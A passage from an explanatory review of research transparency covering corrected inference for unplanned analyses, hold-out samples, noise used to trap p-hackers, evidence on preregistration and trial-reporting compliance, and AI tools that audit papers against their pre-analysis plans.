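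Take a trial with a registered test statistic and an unregistered one, for a second outcome in the same patients. Both have a standard error of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The analyst reports the second outcome only if the first statistic is above 1.96, and both turn out to be 2.5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Remove from the registered statistic the part that moves with the unregistered one. This leaves 2.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is independent of the unregistered statistic.
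2. Hold that remainder fixed and work out when the analyst would have reported the second outcome. The registered statistic is above 1.96 only if 1.25 + 0.5*Z* is above 1.96, where *Z* is the unregistered statistic. So *Z* has to be above 1.42.
3. Treat the observed 2.5 as a draw from a normal curve with everything below 1.42 cut off.
4. Keep every true effect for which 2.5 would not be among the highest or lowest 2.5% of such draws. These effects form the corrected interval. The effect that makes 2.5 the median draw is the corrected estimate.

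The result depends heavily on how close the registered statistic came to its cutoff. In every row below, the unregistered statistic is 2.5 and its usual interval is 0.5 to 4.5.

| Registered statistic | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.2 | −10.7 to 4.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | −1.2 to 4.4 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

An analyst who only just met the condition learns almost nothing from the extra result, while one who met it easily loses nothing to the correction. Sarfati and Vilfort also prove that no other method with an unbiased median does better on average, so the loss of precision in the first row is inherent in the problem. No correction would be needed if the two statistics were uncorrelated.

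They apply the method to an experiment by Bessone and colleagues on sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The plan treated two ways of improving night sleep as separate treatments and let their effects interact with those of workplace naps. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the two, partly because neither had a significant effect on its own. The usual interval for the effect of naps on an overall index runs from 0.031 to 0.182. Conditioning on the researchers' stated reasons for pooling, with a 5% cutoff for significance, changes it to −0.0001 to 0.184. The new interval includes zero and is 22% wider, about as much as if the researchers had discarded a third of their sample. The lower end is 0.025 with a 1% cutoff and −0.041 with a 10% cutoff, so whether the interval includes zero depends on the cutoff the researchers used, which they never specified.

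Some departures from the plan need no correction. The analyst may have forgotten to register something they would have reported anyway, or may have changed the plan after a pilot study on different people. But it can be hard to tell these cases from departures that do need correction. For example, Sarfati and Vilfort count a study of public procurement among the cases that need none, although its researchers added an analysis after discussing the experiment's effects with participants. By Olken's standard, those discussions count as looking at the results.

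To interpret a finding outside the plan, the decision-maker has to verify why the analyst reported it, and usually can't. Suppose an analyst adds an unregistered statistic of 2.5 only because it came out above 1.96. The right confidence interval is then about −4.5 to 4.3. If the analyst claims instead to have left the outcome out of the plan by mistake, the interval shrinks to 0.5 to 4.5. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful method can guarantee its error rate if analysts may state any reason they like. They suggest that journals agree on standard cutoffs, such as 5%, and that analysts show how the interval changes as the cutoff moves. Both steps help when an honest analyst has a hazy memory, but neither would stop an analyst who lies about the reason.

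### Exploring one half and testing on the other

A *hold-out sample* keeps a test valid whatever the analyst's reasons for choosing the hypothesis. The analyst explores one part of the data freely, settles on a hypothesis, and tests it once on the part they have not seen. A chance pattern in the first part is no more likely than any other to appear in the second, so an ordinary 5% test still has a 5% false-positive rate.

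Testing on only part of the data reduces power. In the blood pressure trial, the true effect is 2.5 standard errors, which gives a power of 80% at a critical value of 1.645. A test on half the patients has a standard error √2 times as large, so the effect is only 1.77 standard errors and the power drops to 55%. Getting back to 80% takes twice as many patients. The loss is smaller if the analyst explores less of the data. If they explore a quarter, the test on the rest has a power of 70%, and if they explore a tenth, 77%.

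Exploration can also pick the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the trial measured ten independent outcomes and the pill affects only one of them. An analyst who explores half the data and picks the outcome with the highest statistic will choose the right one about 60% of the time. When the choice is right, the test on the other half succeeds 55% of the time, so the procedure finds the effect in about 33% of trials. Registering all ten outcomes and testing each at the 0.5% level on the full data finds it in 47%. Analysts do better to register the hypotheses they can list in advance and use a hold-out sample for ideas that nobody would have thought to list.

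The decision-maker must be able to verify that the analyst chose the hypothesis without seeing the second part of the data, and tested it on that part only once. An independent custodian can make this possible by releasing the first part, receiving the hypothesis and then running the test on the second. A time stamp cannot show that either condition was met. Using a custodian is practical for a new trial, but not for a public data set that anyone could already have downloaded. Some data are also hard to divide into independent parts, because people in a social network influence each other and one year's economy depends on the last.

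### Noise as bait

*Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes using random errors in published data to trap analysts who search for any correlation they can find. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add such errors to protect people's privacy.

In their model, a data set records whether each of *N* people has a disease and an unlimited number of yes-or-no facts about them, such as whether they carry a particular genetic variant. One variant causes the disease and matches it perfectly. The data's owner flips each variant entry with probability *q* and publishes the result. An analyst proposes a cause, and a policymaker accepts it if it matches the disease perfectly in the original data, which the analyst never sees.

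An informed analyst has narrowed the cause down to two variants, and the wrong one is the exact opposite of the disease. Choosing whichever fits better gives the right answer unless noise flips about half of all the entries for the two, so the informed analyst is almost never caught. An uninformed analyst does best by choosing a variant that matches the disease perfectly in the published data. There are so many variants that one always does, but noise may have created the match. Echenique and He call a variant whose match comes from noise a *bait*. The uninformed analyst's choice passes only if none of its *N* entries was an error, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 100 people and 1% noise, it is a bait 63.4% of the time.

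If a share *h* of analysts are uninformed, and accepting a false cause does as much harm as accepting the true one does good, the best level of noise is

*q* = [*h*/(1 − *h*) ÷ C(2*N* − 1, *N*)]^(1/(*N* − 1)),

where C(2*N* − 1, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* things from 2*N* − 1. For ten people, with half the analysts uninformed, this comes to 28%.

| Entries flipped (ten people) | Uninformed analyst passes | Informed analyst finds the cause | Data needed to measure an effect as precisely as without noise |
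|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 times |
| 1% | 90% | almost 100% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 35% | almost 100% | 1.6 times |
| 28% | 4% | 98% | 5.2 times |

The last column goes beyond the model to cover honest users who want to know how large an effect is, whereas the model's informed analyst only chooses between two opposites. For a variable that splits people evenly, flipping a share *q* of the entries multiplies the measured difference between the groups by 1 − 2*q*. Users who know *q* can scale the estimate back up, but its standard error grows by the same factor. At the model's optimal noise level, they would need five times as much data to make up for this.

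Small amounts of noise work well in the model because a single wrong entry is enough to fail the policymaker's test. An ordinary significance test tolerates much more error. If an uninformed analyst searches many useless variables and finds one with a statistic of 4 in data with 1% noise, its statistic in the original data will be about 3.9, so it will pass easily. The noise would have to be about 25% for the variable to have an even chance of falling below 1.96. Echenique and He simulate a regression with 20 observations and 20 variables, in which some noise still helps when a fifth of analysts are uninformed, but it also makes honest analysts less accurate.

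The decision-maker needs access to the original data and assurance that no analyst has it, but doesn't need to know who had a hypothesis first, or when. Keeping the data secret is hard when important policies depend on the tests, because the public may demand to see the evidence. Echenique and He therefore also consider a data owner who must publish each noisy version used for testing. Analysts can then combine past releases to work out which entries are errors, so the baits gradually stop working, and the owner eventually does best to release the original data.

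## What has preregistration changed in practice?

In the models, a plan works because the decision-maker holds the analyst to it, but real journals and regulators vary in how strictly they do this. *Preregistration* is a public, time-stamped record that a study exists, made before its results are known. It often doesn't include a detailed plan. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from comparing preregistered studies with unregistered ones, and the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

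### How common is selective reporting?

Selective reporting can be measured only when someone other than the analyst keeps a list of the analyst's results. The FDA keeps one because companies must tell it about the trials they run to support an application. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the agency's files with what appeared in journals. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

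Other studies compare a trial's documents with each other, and Dwan and colleagues (2014) reviewed 22 of them, covering 3,140 randomised trials. According to Rosenthal, the review found discrepancies in the use of control variables in 46% to 82% of the relevant trials. This range overstates selective reporting if some protocols were incomplete, or if statisticians found a better method before they saw the results. The reliance on control variables that Lenz and Sahn (2021) found in political science papers is similarly ambiguous, because a control variable can remove a real bias.

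Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) registered an analysis plan before evaluating a village development programme in Sierra Leone. They showed that, without the plan, they could have picked analyses of the same data in which the programme strengthened local institutions, or others in which it weakened them.

### Missing results in economics

Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, listed all 5,057 hypotheses from 317 experiments that economists had registered with the American Economic Association between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years after registration, they found a public result for 42% of the hypotheses. The shares in the table, which comes from their slides, are averages over studies, and a null result is one with a p-value above 0.05.

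| Experiments | Number | Registered hypotheses with a public result | Null share of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 317 | 42% | 64% |
| With a pre-analysis plan | 127 | 44% | 67% |
| With more than ten hypotheses | 137 | 32% | 69% |
| Working paper only | 98 | 52% | 67% |
| Article outside the top five journals | 125 | 56% | 66% |
| Article in a top-five journal | 31 | 41% | 51% |

Sixty-one of the studies had produced no paper. By the slides' figures, these account for about a third of the missing results. The other two thirds belong to hypotheses that authors left out of their papers. Studies without a pre-analysis plan reported about 41% of their hypotheses, so having a plan made little difference to the share reported. Authors also often changed what they had registered. The share of results available drops from 42% to 29% if only those that match the registration without modification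 are counted.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment on the authors. One group got an email encouraging them to report their results, with a blank form. A second group got a form already filled in with the results the researchers had found, and a third got the filled-in form plus an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. The email with a blank form had no significant effect on the share of results available. The filled-in form raised that share by about 6 percentage points, and the offer of help added nothing. Six author teams used the assistance and none followed up on the money.

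Most of this gain came from results that were already public. Of the 221 hypotheses that gained a result, 56% had a hard-to-find one that the team had missed, and 19% had one that the team had judged inconsistent with the registration. The remaining quarter had results that were new to the public.

Authors also explained why 653 hypotheses had no result:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The treatment failed or never took place | 18% |
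| The treatment took place, but nobody collected the data | 31% |
| The data were bad | 6% |
| The data exist, but the analysis is still to be done | 20% |
| The data exist, but the test had too little power | 19% |
| The authors disagreed with how the team read the registration | 5% |

If these answers are honest, more than half of the explained hypotheses had no usable data. A reader who strictly applied the rule of Kasy and Spiess, counting each missing result as the worst possible one, would then penalise many researchers whose fieldwork had gone wrong. The "too little power" answers deserve more suspicion, because a researcher who dislikes a null result can easily describe it that way.

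If analysts hide their bad results, as they do in the models, the hidden results should be worse than the public ones. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues find little sign of this. When researchers supplied more results from their studies, 68% of these were null, which is statistically indistinguishable from the share among results that were already public. But this comparison rests on 27 studies, and researchers with something to hide had the least reason to reply. Even in the groups that got a filled-in form, about two fifths of hypotheses remained unaccounted for.

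Economists may leave registered hypotheses unreported more because reporting takes effort than because they want to hide the results. The first version of the Kasy and Spiess model assumes that each result takes some effort to report. An economist who has registered a dozen hypotheses may be able to publish with only two, and then gains nothing by reporting the others, null or not. Concealment fits the top-five articles better, since they report fewer of their hypotheses and fewer nulls, in the journals where publication is worth most. But there are only 31 of these articles, and they may also omit more because they are short.

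### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known case for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which requires researchers to declare a trial's main outcome, opened in 2000.

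Over the same decades, patients in the trials also became more likely to be taking effective drugs already, such as statins, so a new treatment had less disease left to prevent. The institute may have run out of easy successes too. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out two other explanations, because the share of placebo-controlled trials had not changed and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to find a benefit.

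Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to make one of those measures the main outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in at least 48% of the later trials, close to the earlier 57%. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced most of the gap, though this doesn't prove that earlier researchers did it.

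Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant comparison in 2022 with four newer drugs. Companies had openly reported 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The FDA's files list every trial in both periods, so better treatments can't explain the change. But the sample is small, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the law, the registries and the embarrassment caused by the first study, which all came at about the same time.

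### Papers accepted before their results

Registered reports, which journals accept on the basis of the study plan, show a much larger difference. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of them in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Honest testing and complete publication could hardly produce the 96% rate of positive results. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of results would be positive.

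Part of the gap reflects who chooses to do registered reports. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, and people often replicate a finding because they doubt it. But replications don't account for much of the gap, since the first hypothesis was supported in only half of the 30 registered reports that tested something new.

The comparison can't separate p-hacking from selective publication, because a registered report removes the motive for both. Suppose ordinary studies involved no more p-hacking than registered reports, and 44% of them came out positive. If significant results were always published and only 3% of the others were, 96% of published articles would still be positive. Andrews and Kasy estimated a rate close to that 3% for laboratory experiments in economics.

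### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Most preregistered studies go through ordinary review, and their number has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *How effective is AI for evaluating open science practices?*, cites Hardwicke and colleagues, who found preregistration in about 3% of articles in 2014–2017 and 13% in 2022. Preregistration has become normal in experimental economics. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, counted seven preregistered papers in 19 leading journals in 2017 and 190 in 2023. Researchers they surveyed gave more credence to preregistered tests than to other tests.

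The value of preregistration depends on what the registration contains. Rosenthal notes that the American Economic Association requires researchers to register field experiments before submitting them to its journals. Researchers can meet this requirement by registering after they have seen the results.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They found no meaningful difference between the test statistics of preregistered and other trials. But preregistered trials with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

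The theory predicts this pattern. Registration without an analysis plan shows that a study exists, which helps against a company that hides whole trials. But the analyst can still choose the control variables, the sample and the form of the equation, and in a single field experiment those choices leave the most room for selective reporting. To restrain the analyst, registration must also specify the test. Heart trials may have changed more because registration fixed their main outcome and because their reports follow a conventional analysis.

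There are other explanations for what Brodeur and colleagues found. Teams that write complete plans may have more money, larger samples and more scruples, and might p-hack less even without a plan. The test statistics also come only from published papers. The usual statistical tests for p-hacking mostly fail to detect the fast kind, so a detailed plan might have a larger effect than the comparison shows, or might mainly discourage the kind that the tests can detect.

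The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker in psychology. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had about as many positive results and statistical errors, and their effects were about the same size. They had larger samples and were more likely to include a power analysis.

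The psychologist Luke Conway relies on this comparison in arguing that preregistration should be a small part of quality control. Conway (2026), in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, grants that it can be valuable but objects to readers who would let one preregistered study outweigh hundreds of others. He also argues that the case for preregistration fails if the older literature was never badly biased, but the antidepressant trials suggest that, at least in medicine, it was.

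The 193 pairs don't show how well preregistration works, because both groups contain only published studies. Even if preregistration made every analyst honest, selective publication could hide the improvement. If journals still printed only 3% of insignificant results, 96% of the published preregistered studies would be positive, just like the rest. The null finding still means that readers, who see only published studies, can't assume that a preregistered one comes from an unselected set.

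### Vague plans and unreported departures

Some plans leave the analyst as free as before. For *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2023) read 195 plans that economists and political scientists had registered between 2011 and 2016. About three quarters defined the main outcome precisely enough to prevent later adjustment, and about two thirds spelled out the statistical model. Among the 93 projects where they could compare the plan with a paper, only 61% of the papers reported every main hypothesis in the plan. In 18%, the paper tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and most of those papers did not say so.

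These were early plans, and authors may have learned since. But medicine had a longer tradition of preregistration and still had trouble following its plans. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* covers trials published in six leading medical journals in early 2018. Of the 89 trials with a public plan for the main outcome, 54 (61%) departed from it in at least one way that the trial's published article didn't explain. Thirteen had changed the statistical model and 12 had excluded additional patients. One plan allowed the analyst to choose which patients to analyse after looking at the data.

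Not all of these changes favour the analyst. Seven trials switched from an unadjusted analysis to an adjusted one, but four switched the other way. Some changes may be mistakes, since following a specification can be hard. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, describes an exercise in which 146 teams, given the same question, estimated the same effect. When the organisers imposed a shared research design, the teams agreed less than before, partly because some failed to follow it. Agreement improved once the organisers also restricted how teams cleaned and prepared the data.

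This weakens a simple reading of the 61%, but it doesn't make the departures harmless. A plan keeps a test's false positive rate at its stated level only if the analyst runs the planned test. An analyst who departs from the plan by accident, sees a good result and fails to check has selected the result unintentionally. The exercise also suggests that plans should cover data cleaning, which many leave out.

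### Late results and unused fines

Medicine is the only field covered here in which the law requires researchers to report results. Under the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, whoever is responsible for a trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and declare its outcome measures. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, apart from the earliest safety studies. Results are due within a year after researchers finish measuring the main outcome, though companies can get extra time if the product is not yet approved.

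*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time. (Dai and colleagues print the number as 722, which would be 17%.) By the end of the study, 64% had been reported. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. Incentives to hide results don't easily explain this pattern on their own, since companies have the most money at stake. Companies also have staff whose job is to meet filing deadlines, which suggests that the effort of reporting matters too.

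Late reporting can matter a great deal even when it is not deliberate. Dai and colleagues recall that Merck delayed releasing post-approval trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. They also cite legal filings showing that GSK had concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Doctors kept prescribing both drugs before the evidence came out.

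The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations handled in one proceeding. A further fine of up to $10,000 a day, which rises with inflation, applies only if the results are still missing 30 days after the FDA sends a notice. The US National Institutes of Health can also withhold money from grant holders who fail to report. The FDA sent its first notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By mid-2024 it had sent only a handful of notices and had fined nobody.

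A sponsor's best response to such a rule is to wait. The large fine starts only after a warning, so a company that reports as soon as it is warned risks little, and warnings are very rare. In the models, analysts comply because the decision-maker commits to an unpleasant response. Here the law allows that response but it is hardly ever used, which is close to having no commitment. The 64% who eventually reported did so mostly for other reasons, such as company policy, pressure from campaigners or a wish to obey the law.

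Journals can refuse a paper that omits registered results, which is easier than imposing a fine. But they seldom know when results are missing, because someone has to find the registration and compare it with the manuscript line by line.

### Checking papers against their plans

Comparing a registration with the paper takes work, which is one reason that undisclosed departures survive peer review. *RegCheck* (2026), which introduces an AI tool for making the comparison, notes that reviewers already have too much to do and that some authors may not know they have departed from their own registration. Authors who run the tool before submitting could correct or disclose such departures.

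AI tools have started to do this work on a large scale in medicine. Research presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, used language models to track changes to the declared outcomes of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Changes were common in trials of FDA-regulated drugs, and more common in those with industry funding, but they have become rarer over time. The research compared outcomes only within the registry. It left for later work the comparison with published articles, where a switch would mislead doctors. In economics, Clemens and Mahajan (2026) examine the plans themselves in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*.

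Related tools are improving fast. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how often AI checkers find errors in policy evaluation papers. In papers containing a single error, the best model found 99% of errors in July 2026, up from around 30% eighteen months earlier. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published code and data packages of articles in five economics journals. Across 4,452 packages, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

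A plan lists what the analyst intended to report, so checking a paper against it can reveal omissions that rerunning the code would miss. The check works only as far as the plan is precise. If a plan says that the analyst will "control for relevant characteristics", every set of controls complies with it, and analysts who expect an automatic check have a reason to write plans like that. A journal would have to reject vague plans before it could rely on the check.

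Automated checks also leave open what an editor should do when a paper omits registered hypotheses. Suppose a tool reports that a paper omits four of its nine. Under Kasy and Spiess's rule, the editor would treat all four as failures. But judging by the reasons economists gave for such omissions, the data for about half of the omitted hypotheses may never have existed, and comparing the paper with its registration cannot show which half. The editor would have to ask the authors for the survey forms or field records, or take their word.
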